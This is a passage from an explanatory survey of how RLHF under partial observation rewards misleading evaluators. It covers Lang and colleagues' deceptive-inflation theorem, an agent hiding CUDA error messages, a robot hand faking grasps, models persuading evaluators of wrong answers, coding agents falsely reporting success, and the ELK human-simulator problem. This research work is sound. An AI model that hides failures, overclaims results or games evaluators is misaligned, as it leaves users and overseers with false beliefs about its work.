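- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true return.

A policy is "deceptive" here if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not the agent intends anything. Overjustification can be harmful even though it leaves the person better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly hour with an adviser on the details of last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

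Their main theorem concerns a policy π_obs with the highest believed return and a policy π* with the highest true return. If neither policy is also best by the other standard, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*. The proof starts from the fact that a person cannot overrate and underrate the same sequence, so E⁺ − E⁻ is always G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy gives Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ = J_obs − J. Subtracting this equation for π* from the one for π_obs and rearranging gives

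$$\big[\bar{E}^{+}(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - \bar{E}^{+}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\bar{E}^{-}(\pi^*) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big] = \big[J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big]$$

Both brackets on the right are positive because each policy is strictly better by its own standard, so at least one bracket on the left must be positive too. If the first is positive, the policy shows deceptive inflation, and if the second is positive, it shows overjustification. This algebra also holds when observations are random. The theorem assumes deterministic observations only to ensure that RLHF maximises believed return.

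The theorem does not give the size of the loss, and overestimation by itself does not show that a policy is bad. Lang and colleagues construct one case in which training selects the best action even though it looks better than it is. In another, the selected action is better than it looks, but a different action would have been better.

### A hidden error message

In the main example, an agent earns 1 point for installing a graphics card driver. It can stop there or try to install CUDA, software for running programs on the card. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add a command that suppresses error messages, but a hidden failure subtracts 1 more point because the person dislikes it more than an open one. The person judges the agent by its log. A successful installation always appears there, but a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the driver.

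Suppose the installation works half the time, and a person who sees only the driver in the log thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure. They score this log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. An open failure scores 1 − 5 = −4, so a hidden failure looks 2 points better, although it is really 1 point worse. The table compares this person with a more suspicious one, in a case where the installation rarely works.

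| Policy | Works 50% of the time, 50% suspicion: true return | Believed return | Works 10% of the time, 90% suspicion: true return | Believed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. The person overrates it by an average of 1.5 points, so this is deceptive inflation. RLHF no longer selects this policy once the person's suspicion passes 5/6, or about 83%.

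In the second case, the agent should stop after installing the driver, but the short log makes the person think it has probably hidden a failure. RLHF therefore selects a policy of openly attempting the next step, which fails nine times in ten. The agent gives up 3.5 points of true return so that the person no longer underrates it, which is called overjustification.

In another example from the paper, an agent gives up points to look good. It installs the programming language Python, worth 1 point, and can then try to add the NumPy package, worth 5 more. A failed attempt loses 1 point and appears in the log, but a success normally leaves no message. The agent can prove that it succeeded by printing a long log that the person would rather not read. Suppose this loses 1 point and the installation works half the time. The policy with the normal log then earns 3 points on average, and the one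 with the long log earns 2.5. But if the person sees no message and believes there is only a 10% chance that NumPy was installed, they score the normal policy at 0.75 on average, so RLHF selects the long log.

Lang and colleagues also trained agents on the choices of a simulated evaluator, varying the evaluator's beliefs and the size of the penalties. In the CUDA example the agents changed their behaviour exactly where the algebra predicted, and in the NumPy example they did so in all but four settings. These simulations confirm the calculations, but they don't test whether real people form beliefs this way.

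### The robot hand

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early RLHF experiment in which researchers trained simulated robots on people's choices between short video clips. One robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on the video.

The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. They don't report how often the trick worked, so the case shows only that it can happen.

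Judging the original video more carefully might not have been enough. Suppose a fake grasp looks identical to a real one, and a real attempt sometimes visibly misses. An evaluator who prefers clips that seem to show a grasp will teach the robot to pretend, because pretending never looks like a miss, while an evaluator with the opposite preference will teach it to miss. Lang and colleagues use an example like this to show that sometimes no pattern of choices between observations will lead standard RLHF to the best action. The white lines avoid this problem by changing what the evaluator can see.

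### Experiments on misled evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge language models' outputs before and after the models were trained. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. The researchers hired 35 people experienced in reading and question answering, and gave them three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Each task used 250 questions. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the trained model, and they earned more for correct judgements.

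For the story task, the researchers trained one model on a general reward learned from people's preferences between chatbot answers, and another on a reward learned from judgements of similar arguments. The table's last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
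|---|---|---|---|
| Story, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Story, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models' outputs were hardly more likely to be correct, but people approved them more often. Lower effort does not explain this, since evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained story models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote even when it was wrong.

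These evaluators had the story or program in front of them, so nothing was hidden as the CUDA error was. Their view was partial because they lacked the time to check everything. Their pay gave them a reason to report what they believed, so the rising error rates are evidence that they held false beliefs about correctness, not just that they liked the trained models' style.

It is less clear that ordinary RLHF produces this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the story task were never given the story. They could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text. The training code also cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, which left the policy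 little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to be persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, using a newer model that could read the whole story and reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the stories short again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the other story setting or the programming task, in which the code had truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

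Chandna and colleagues also didn't repeat the human study. Their critique changes the explanation for the 2024 result, but not the finding that evaluators approved more wrong answers from the trained models. The reward model never saw the story, which is an extreme case of partial observation. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the missing information, being right became a better way to earn the reward. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but think the experiment provides little evidence of how strong this incentive is in normal training.

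### When the agent writes the report

Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend on the state of the world and not directly on what the agent does. They mention a further risk, an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the savings are growing. Agents that write software or handle customer requests now routinely report on their own work, and many users see little else. *MCAIR* (2026) defines a report as unfaithful if it claims or strongly implies that the agent completed a task when the record of its actions doesn't support this. It also notes the opposite case, in which the agent completes the task but doesn't claim to have. The two cases correspond to overestimation and underestimation, respectively.

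*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the agents' own records. It found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of the reports, counting claims that went beyond the evidence without necessarily being false. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated the agent's success.

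In one of these sessions, a user reported that a database was missing some tables. The agent added code and said that the tables would now exist. When the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared, and the agent found that its code discarded every instruction for creating a table. The agent's report gave no hint of the failure, so the user had to run the program to discover it. Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of the agent's working time.

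Other sources suggest that the problem is widespread. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users described, and in 10.3% of these reports the agent had misrepresented its own actions. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI now track false claims of completion or success when they assess their own models.

An agent may give a false report because it is mistaken, rather than because training has rewarded inflation. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents controlled a robot and had to judge from camera images and other sensor readings whether they had succeeded. Three agents wrongly claimed success in 15.0%, 26.8% and 34.2% of their failed attempts. None of them had access to the automatic check that decided the result, so some of these claims may have been honest errors.

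These studies compare reports with outcomes, but they don't measure what the readers believed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) also tests readers, although they are AI models. Among failed customer-service tasks, agents claimed success in 45% of the airline cases and 47% of the retail cases. Advani then gave transcripts to five language models and asked whether the agent had completed the task. No model distinguished false successes from real ones with an AUC above 0.65 (guessing scores 0.5), whichever instructions it was given. Transcripts with confident words such as "successfully" received completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of the actual outcome.

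The AI judges therefore formed false beliefs about outcomes even when the transcript contained the evidence. A newer model did much better when it checked systematically. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra compare each claim in a report with the agent's records, guided by their list of common misstatements. It scored 93.06% on a measure that weights recognising faithful and unfaithful reports equally, about 13 percentage points higher than when it was simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

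Agents falsely claimed success in only 3% of their failures in Advani's telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. This fits the theory, since an agent gains nothing by overstating its results if the evaluator can see the outcome. But the telecom tasks differed from the rest in other ways too, and Advani calls for more tests before drawing a causal conclusion.

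### False belief and flattery

To show that people hold a false belief about an outcome, a study has to record both what they believe and what is true. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) did this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam. The participants had finished secondary school but generally couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and received a bonus for every correct judgement. Each group had 25 people. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

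| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 61% | 53% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| The answer and the model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

In every group, people accepted about half of the wrong answers. The bonus gave them no reason to approve an answer they thought was wrong, so this is evidence of false belief rather than flattery. There is weaker evidence that one-sided arguments led people to accept more wrong answers. These arguments raised overall acceptance from 57.3% to 66.0%, but they raised it more for right answers than for wrong ones. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily account for a difference of 5 percentage points.

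Flattery can raise approval without changing what a person believes about the outcome. Someone who knows that an essay is mediocre may still give a higher rating to an assistant that praises it. Research on sycophancy, in which AI systems tell users what they want to hear, often has to separate the two effects. *Pander Score* (2026) scores the credence a reply gives to a claim separately from the reply's valence, or how positive it is. Its AI judges agreed with individual human ratings more closely on valence (a correlation of 0.76) than on credence (0.54), which suggests that tone is easier to recognise. But scoring a reply doesn't measure what its reader came to believe, so it cannot show that the reader has a false belief about an outcome.

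Approval can also depend on how an answer looks. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators were more satisfied with chatbot answers that had more depth and more references, even when the quality was questionable. They may have falsely believed that the references were sound, or they may simply have preferred answers that looked thorough. Asking them whether each reference supported its claim, and then checking the references, would show which explanation is right.

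### When hiding information helps the person

An assistant that restricts what a person sees may still be acting in their interest. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2024) studies an assistant that shares the person's true objective exactly. In an assistance game, both earn the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function, so the assistant has to learn it. "Partially observable" means that each of them may see only part of the world. The assistant interferes with observations if another action with the same effects and the same immediate reward would have given the person more information.

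Usually such an assistant has good reason to reveal errors. In one of their examples, it installs CUDA with a 50% chance of success, and the person then decides whether to run an experiment. The experiment earns 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. A person who doesn't know the result should skip the experiment and earn 0, since running it would lose half a point on average. If the assistant turns on the log, the person runs the experiment only after a success and earns 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns on the log.

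In another example, the person has to pick a version of CUDA from a list. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with the person's other software but has no way to tell them. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list, so that whatever the person picks will work. This counts as interference, because the full list contains more information about which versions exist.

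Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to hide anything in this way if it has no private information, or if it can send the person unlimited messages without penalty. They also prove that interference is never necessary when it is judged by the assistant's whole policy instead of its separate actions. If the person knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, they learn more from the shorter list than they would from the full one. The proofs show that some optimal combination of assistant and human behaviour avoids interference, so the results depend on the person responding optimally.

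When people respond less well, the assistant can have other reasons to interfere. Suppose someone wants to run a job and has to choose between two computers that both have fast CPUs. It would help the assistant to learn whether the person prefers fast GPUs, because it will later have to choose for them. It can make one of the computers appear to have GPUs and watch which one the person picks, but this gives the person a false belief about the computers. The assistant wouldn't need to do this if it and the person could talk to each other.

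Noisy rationality provides a further reason, even if neither side has private information. Suppose one of two settings for a command is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary only identifies the better setting, which its reader can then expect to be worth 4 on average. With β at 1, a person earns an average of about 3.93 after reading the summary and 3.86 after reading the manual. The summary does better because people in this model make most of their mistakes when the options seem close, and the summary hides which cases are close.

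It is still unacceptable for an agent to hide a failed installation. The assistant in these games maximises the true return, so it interferes only when doing so helps the person. RLHF under partial observation instead maximises the return the human believes the agent achieved, so it selects a policy that hides the error message, even though this lowers the true return from 3.5 to 3.

Interference and deceptive inflation can also affect the person's beliefs differently. Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, so that things they think 70% likely happen 70% of the time. For such a person, the believed return J_obs equals the true return J, because overestimation and underestimation cancel out on average. Interference may make them less certain, but it cannot make the agent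 look better overall than it is. Deceptive inflation by a policy that maximizes believed return depends on the person not knowing that policy.

A user who sees only a short list or a short log may not be able to tell which kind of agent produced it. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override them. In their CUDA example, the short list is just as useful if the assistant says that it has removed the incompatible versions. But in Lang and colleagues' example, if the agent says that it hides its errors, the person will know that a log showing only the driver means a failed installation and will score it at −5. The believed return of hiding errors then falls from 4.5 to 3, below the 3.5 for installing openly.

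## Recovering the true objective from mistaken feedback

Standard RLHF treats a person's feedback as a judgement of what the agent actually did. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose treating it as a judgement of what the person believed the agent did. For example, the evaluators praised the robot hand for hiding the object from the camera because they thought it was grasping the object. A learning algorithm that accounts for this belief can infer that grasping is good and reward real grasps.

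### True features and believed features

Lang and Forré assume that people judge behaviour by its features, such as whether a box ends up within reach and whether any water spills. Their belief model has four parts:

- a list of features that the person cares about
- λ_f(τ), the true strength of feature f in trajectory τ
- ε_f(o), the strength that the person believes f to have after seeing observation o
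- 𝒱, the set of admissible values, which reflects anything the designers already know about what the person could want

The person attaches a value r_f to each feature. The true return of a trajectory, and the score the person gives an observation, are then

$$G(\tau) = \sum_f \lambda_f(\tau)\, r_f, \qquad G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_f \varepsilon_f(o)\, r_f$$

The sums that give the scores and the true returns use the same values. A learner that knows the belief model can therefore work out the values from the scores, then use them to calculate the true returns.

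Suppose the person in the box example values a box within reach at 10 and a spill at −200. The person scores three video clips of the robot. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the strength of "box within reach" and "spill".

| Clip | What happened | What the person believes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean handover | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 10 |
| Spill hidden behind the box | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 10 |
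| Spill in plain view | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | −190 |

The learner's belief model specifies that the person cannot see the hidden spill, so the learner treats the second score as a score for a clean handover. It infers from the first two scores that a box within reach is worth 10, and from the third that a box and a spill together are worth −190, so a spill must be worth −200. The learner can now correctly score a handover with a hidden spill at −190, even though the person always mistakes it for a clean one.

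A learner that attributes the scores to what actually happened gets two different scores for the same features. If it averages them, and nine out of ten spills in its data are hidden, it values a trajectory with a spill at −10 and so estimates the penalty for the spill itself at only 20. With a 5% risk of a spill, place A then scores 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 9, and the robot prefers it to B, which scores 8. If the learner can distinguish hidden spills from visible ones, it may penalise only the visible ones, which leads to deceptive inflation.

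Without the third clip, the person never sees a spill. The other two scores still show that a box within reach is worth 10, but they don't determine the value of a spill, which could be −200, 0 or +500. A robot that settled on +500 would tip the cup over on purpose.

Lang and Forré give a similar example in which an evaluator rates blocks of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them, so a learner could end up rewarding vulnerabilities. Adding one block whose vulnerability the evaluator notices solves the problem, even though they still miss the first one.

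### What the feedback leaves open

Let Λ be the linear map from a set of values r to the true returns of all trajectories, and let E be the linear map from r to the person's scores for all observations. Suppose that r contains the person's real values, and that a different admissible set r̃ would have produced the same scores.

1. The difference d = r̃ − r has no effect on the scores, so Ed = 0.
2. Lang and Forré take 𝒱 to be a vector space, so d is also in 𝒱.
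3. A learner that adopts r̃ instead of r gets the returns wrong by Λd.

Conversely, adding any such d to the real values leaves the scores unchanged. The feedback ambiguity is therefore

$$\text{Amb} = \{\Lambda d : d \in \mathcal{V},\ E d = 0\}$$

Without the third clip, d can be any change in the value of a spill, and it alters the return of every trajectory that contains a spill. Because the formula doesn't include the person's real values, designers who know the belief model can calculate the ambiguity before they collect any feedback and use the result to choose their clips.

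Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the ambiguity is zero. They prove that a model is complete if the believed feature vectors span the true ones, meaning that for every trajectory τ there are numbers z such that

$$\lambda(\tau) = \sum_o z_{\tau o}\, \varepsilon(o), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad G(\tau) = \sum_o z_{\tau o}\, G_{\text{obs}}(o)$$

If all values are admissible, a complete model must also satisfy this condition. The person can misread many observations without violating it, but any kind of harm that can happen must sometimes appear to them to have happened.

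Prior knowledge about the person's values can make up for missing observations. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a child scores four stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. From scores of −3, 1, 0 and 4, the learner infers that the child values these features at −2, 2, 1 and −1. Without the third story, the only scary one, the learner could not infer the value of scariness. But if the designers know that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, the learner can infer all four values from the other three stories.

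People in RLHF usually choose between clips instead of scoring them, so their choices reveal only differences in score. If every clip shows a delivered box, the choices reveal that a spill subtracts 200 but not that the delivery adds 10. A learner might then conclude that the robot should leave the box where it is. Lang and Forré show that this problem disappears when the strengths of all the features add up to the same total in every observation and every trajectory. A constant error in the scores then shifts every return by the same amount, which doesn't affect the choice of policy.

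### Beliefs about whole trajectories

The 2024 model by Lang and colleagues, in which the person gives a probability to every sequence of states, is a special case. Its features are the individual steps of a trajectory. The true strength of a feature is the number of times that step occurs, with later steps discounted, and the believed strength is the average of this number over the person's beliefs:

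$$\varepsilon(o) = \sum_{\tau} B(\tau \mid o)\, \lambda(\tau)$$

The ambiguity is then the set of return functions that some reward function can produce and that average to zero under the person's beliefs, whatever the person observes.

This ambiguity is serious in the CUDA example but absent in the NumPy example. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the person's feedback reveals only the average value of the two cases. A learner could give a very high value to succeeding with errors suppressed and a very low value to succeeding with errors visible, and still match all the feedback.

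Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated person whose beliefs the learner knew. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of the four settings, while a learner that took the person's beliefs into account found it in three. The remaining ambiguity caused that learner's one failure, in a CUDA setting. The other CUDA setting had the same ambiguity, so the researchers attribute the learner's success there to luck.

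They also prove that when the ambiguity is zero, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs leads to only a small error in the inferred returns. The size of the resulting error depends on the observations. Suppose the person is certain of the spill in plain view, but the learner assumes they are 99% sure. It infers that a spill is worth about −202 instead of −200. Now suppose the only evidence about spills is a clip of a damp patch. The person thinks there is a 1% chance that the patch is a spill, and scores the clip at 8. If the learner assumes 2%, the same error of one percentage point leads it to infer a value of −100, half the true value.

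### A richer model can stand in for the true one

Lang and colleagues acknowledged that people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex environment. It is more realistic to assume that people form beliefs about features, but nobody has a full list of the features a person uses. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a different model is acceptable.

One belief model covers another if, for any admissible values in the other model, it has admissible values that give the same true returns and the same scores. If a complete model covers the person's true belief model, a learner can use it without knowing the true one. Some values in the covering model match both the person's scores and the true returns. Any other values that match the scores differ from these only in ways that don't affect the scores, and completeness means that such differences don't affect the returns either.

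Suppose the learner records spills to the left and right of the cup as separate features, while the person minds both equally. The learner's model covers the person's, because both kinds of spill can be assigned a value of −200. However, it may need more feedback. If every spill the person saw went to the left, their own model would be complete, but the value of right-hand spills would be undetermined in the learner's. The designers could show the person a spill on the right, or allow only equal values for the two sides.

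Lang and Forré work through a similar case on a two-by-two grid, where a movable hand should press a fixed button. The person sees the grid from below, so they can tell left from right but not up from down. They don't care how the scene is oriented. A learner can recover the true objective if its model includes this indifference and the fact that only presses can earn reward. If its model omits the indifference, it might reward a press in one arrangement and penalise it by the same amount in the mirror image. The two arrangements look the same from below, so no feedback would reveal the mistake.

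A sufficient condition for covering is that a single linear translation Ψ converts the learner's features, λ̂ and ε̂, into the person's:

$$\Psi\,\hat{\lambda}(\tau) = \lambda(\tau) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Psi\,\hat{\varepsilon}(o) = \varepsilon(o)$$

In the example with two kinds of spill, Ψ adds the left and right spills together. The same translation has to work both for what happened and for what the person believes happened. It has to exist, but nobody needs to write it down.

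### Using a foundation model's internal features

Lang and Forré suggest taking the learner's features from a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data, like those behind chatbots. As the network processes its input, it produces a long list of internal numbers called activations. Researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to linear combinations of activations, and tools called sparse autoencoders can translate activations into features that people can interpret. This is some evidence that a suitable Ψ exists. The method would work as follows:

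1. Give the network what the person saw, in a way that makes it understand the scene as the person did, and record the activations ε̂(o).
2. Fit one weight to each activation so that the weighted sum predicts the person's score.
3. Apply the same weights to the activations λ̂(τ) that the unrestricted network produces when it reads the whole trajectory.

The first step is easiest when the person is only missing data. The designers can then use the same network for both sets of activations and withhold the data the person could not see. The method is almost the same as standard RLHF, except that the reward model receives only the data the person could see while it trains on their feedback.

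Often, though, the network understands the same data better than the person does. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that streams laser measurements of its surroundings to its operator. The operator receives all the measurements but cannot interpret them, while the drone's AI can use them to work out the shape and distance of objects.

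For such cases, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the network to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal. A prompt may change the network's output without changing what its activations represent. Lie detection researchers have found activations that indicate whether a statement is true even when the model's output is false. An earlier version of the network could also represent the same concept with different activations, so weights fitted to it might not work on the later version.

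The unrestricted network also has to recognise every feature that matters to the person. Lang and Forré's example of such a feature is whether the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, is true. They thought only a vastly superhuman model could determine this. The answer must also appear in the network's activations as it processes the trajectory, so the ability to find a proof through long work isn't enough.

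Lang and Forré's paper is purely theoretical, and no experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether a covering model can recover a person's objective. Lang and Forré suggest starting such tests with simulated people whose beliefs the researchers know. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a learner interprets preferences using probabilities for the hidden state. The learner calculates these probabilities from a learned model of the environment, so the paper doesn't test whether a learner can represent a person's mistakes. Dandekar and colleagues' human study supports the premise that beliefs affect feedback, but it didn't try to recover what the participants wanted.

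### Who knows what the person believed?

A covering model doesn't have to match the person's concepts exactly, but it still has to represent their beliefs. Feedback alone cannot show which belief model is right, for much the same reason that behaviour alone cannot separate wants from biases in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Lang and Forré point out that one trivial model always fits. Its single feature, "goodness", has the true return as its true strength and the person's score as its believed strength, so nobody could write the model down without already knowing the true objective.

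A belief model is therefore useful only if it is easier to specify than the objective, which is clearly true in some cases. For example, an engineer can work out from a camera's position that a spill was out of sight, without knowing how much the person minds spills. The learner can also ignore feedback when the person's beliefs are unknown. In the box example, it could leave out the clip with the hidden spill, because the other two clips determine both values. Lang and Forré suggest fitting the weights only on data where the belief model is correct, though someone then has to identify those data.

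### Values that do not add up

Adding up separate values may misrepresent what people want. Suppose water on the wiring does no harm while the power is off but does 200 units of harm when it is on. No sum of separate values for "water on the wiring" and "power on" can represent this, because each is harmless without the other.

A third feature, "water on live wiring", solves the problem. With enough combined features, a sum can represent any objective, but the learner needs feedback on all those features. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 possible combinations. If the person's values could be anything, the learner would need at least that many observations, and the person would have to recognise the combinations well enough for their beliefs to span them. Lang and Forré leave objectives that are not linear in the features to later work.

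### Concepts with no counterpart in the world

The belief model assumes that every feature has a true strength in every trajectory. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) questions whether a true strength always exists. People care about things they infer rather than observe, such as the happiness of someone they will never meet. They want that person to actually be happy, and a convincing picture of happiness would not satisfy them. But some of the things they care about may not exist, and it is unclear what an AI system should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts.

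The pointers problem is to find out what, if anything, in the world or in an AI system's model corresponds to a variable in a person's model. According to Wentworth, if the system uses the person's model, it may make bad predictions, but if it uses a better one, the things the person values may not be defined in it.

Suppose someone praises a household robot for leaving a lamp on because they believe the light comforts ghosts. Designers could set the true strength of the feature "happy ghosts" to 0, and the robot would stop doing this. The person might agree with the change once they learned that there were no ghosts, or they might still want the lamp on because they had grown fond of it, and neither the true features nor the believed ones are enough to determine which.

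The problem is less severe for ordinary concepts. Wentworth argues that even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise trees, because they form a repeating pattern that helps with prediction. The same is probably true of spills. Things that people have no concepts for are harder. Wentworth notes that genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's picture of the world, in which case their feedback could not have covered it.

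### Predicting approval instead of the truth

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows about things people cannot check. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between the system's model of the world and a human's. The full report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and chooses a plan whose footage looks good to people. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The system must in some sense know about the tampering, or it could not have predicted the footage.

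One could train a "reporter" to predict from the system's internal state whether the diamond is still there, using cases simple enough for people to label with confidence. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on these cases. A "direct translator" converts the information in the system's internal state into human terms, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. The two disagree only when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, which is when a correct answer matters most. If the labelers make any mistakes, the human simulator fits the training data better because it reproduces them.

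Lang and Forré's method is meant to avoid rewarding copied mistakes by attributing feedback to what people believed. But the features can still include a human simulator. Suppose one of the foundation model's features is a forecast of the score the person will give. The table adds this forecast as a third number.

| Clip | What happened | What the person believes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean handover | (1, 0, 10) | (1, 0, 10) | 10 |
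| Hidden spill | (1, 1, 10) | (1, 0, 10) | 10 |
| Spill in plain view | (1, 1, −190) | (1, 1, −190) | −190 |

The person's real values, (10, −200, 0), match all three scores. So do the values (0, 0, 1), which give weight only to the forecast and none to the box or the spill. The hidden spill scores −190 under the first set and 10 under the second. More feedback from this person cannot distinguish between them, because an accurate forecast always matches the score. The covering theorem no longer applies, because the extra feature has made the model incomplete, and no combination of the believed vectors produces the hidden spill's vector, (1, 1, 10). Designers could declare the forecast inadmissible, but they would first have to find it among the network's activations.

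The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a different remedy, which is to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the system's internal state. This would work against a human simulator that used only the footage. But a simulator could get around it by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary with the state without reporting the information it contains.

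Friedl and colleagues call an agent honest if it accurately reports its own beliefs. They show that correct feedback can sometimes give an agent an incentive to be honest. But they also prove that no training method that relies on feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct, because an agent that simulates the evaluation can behave just as well in training. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce either agent. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine the network's internals, such as finding the forecast feature and excluding it.

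## Whether approval counts when it rests on a false belief

When the policy a person approves of is not the one that serves them best, an agent has to choose between the two, even if it knows exactly what the person wants and which of their beliefs are false. In the box example, the person approves of place A only because they think the cup is empty, and a designer has to decide how much weight to give that approval.

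### Four criteria and four cases

The table states four possible criteria for accepting a policy π, where J is the true return and J_H the believed return.

| Criterion | π is acceptable if |
|---|---|
| Present approval | No other available policy has a higher J_H |
| Bounded loss | J(π) is at most ε below the best available true return |
| Requirements met | π satisfies the person's whole expectation set under the real dynamics |
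| Informed approval | No other available policy would have a higher J_H once true facts had corrected the person's model |

Bounded loss is a safety bound set as a fixed number of points. It uses the true return here, so it assumes that the designers wrote the right reward.

Three of the four test cases are familiar. The box robot uses place A beside a full cup. A guide robot takes the ten-minute detour because its user insists on it, wrongly believing that the shortcut carries a 10% risk of a fall. A coding agent tries to install CUDA, which works half the time in this version, and hides any error message. The fourth case comes from the philosopher Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986). Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill, craves milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, so milk would make him worse and clear fluids would help. Suppose a robot brings him the milk. Lonnie expects milk to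 be worth 6 points and water 2, but they are really worth −4 and 5.

The table gives the best alternative's score in brackets and allows a loss of 1 point.

| Policy | Believed return | True return | Present approval | Bounded loss | Requirements met | Informed approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box at A | 10 (8) | 0 (8) | Pass | Fail | Fail, if spills must stay below 1 in 1,000 | Fail |
| Detour | −10 (−14) | −10 (−4) | Pass | Fail | Pass, if the user must arrive and not fall | Fail |
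| Milk | 6 (2) | −4 (5) | Pass | Fail | Depends on the wording | Fail |
| Hidden error | 4.5 (3.5) | 3 (3.5) | Pass | Pass | Pass, if the driver must work | Fail |

Every policy passes the test of present approval, so that test offers no protection against a false belief. The agent that hides errors passes the bounded-loss test because hiding them lowers the true return by only half a point. Whether the milk meets Lonnie's requirements depends on whether he required a glass of milk or a settled stomach.

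All four policies fail on informed approval. If the correction is complete and doesn't change the person's values, their believed return becomes the true return. Informed approval is then the same as bounded loss with ε = 0, so a policy fails even if it is only a hundredth of a point below the best. The two criteria differ when the correction is partial, when it changes what the person values, or when the person objects to something the score omits, such as being deceived.

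### What a corrected person would want

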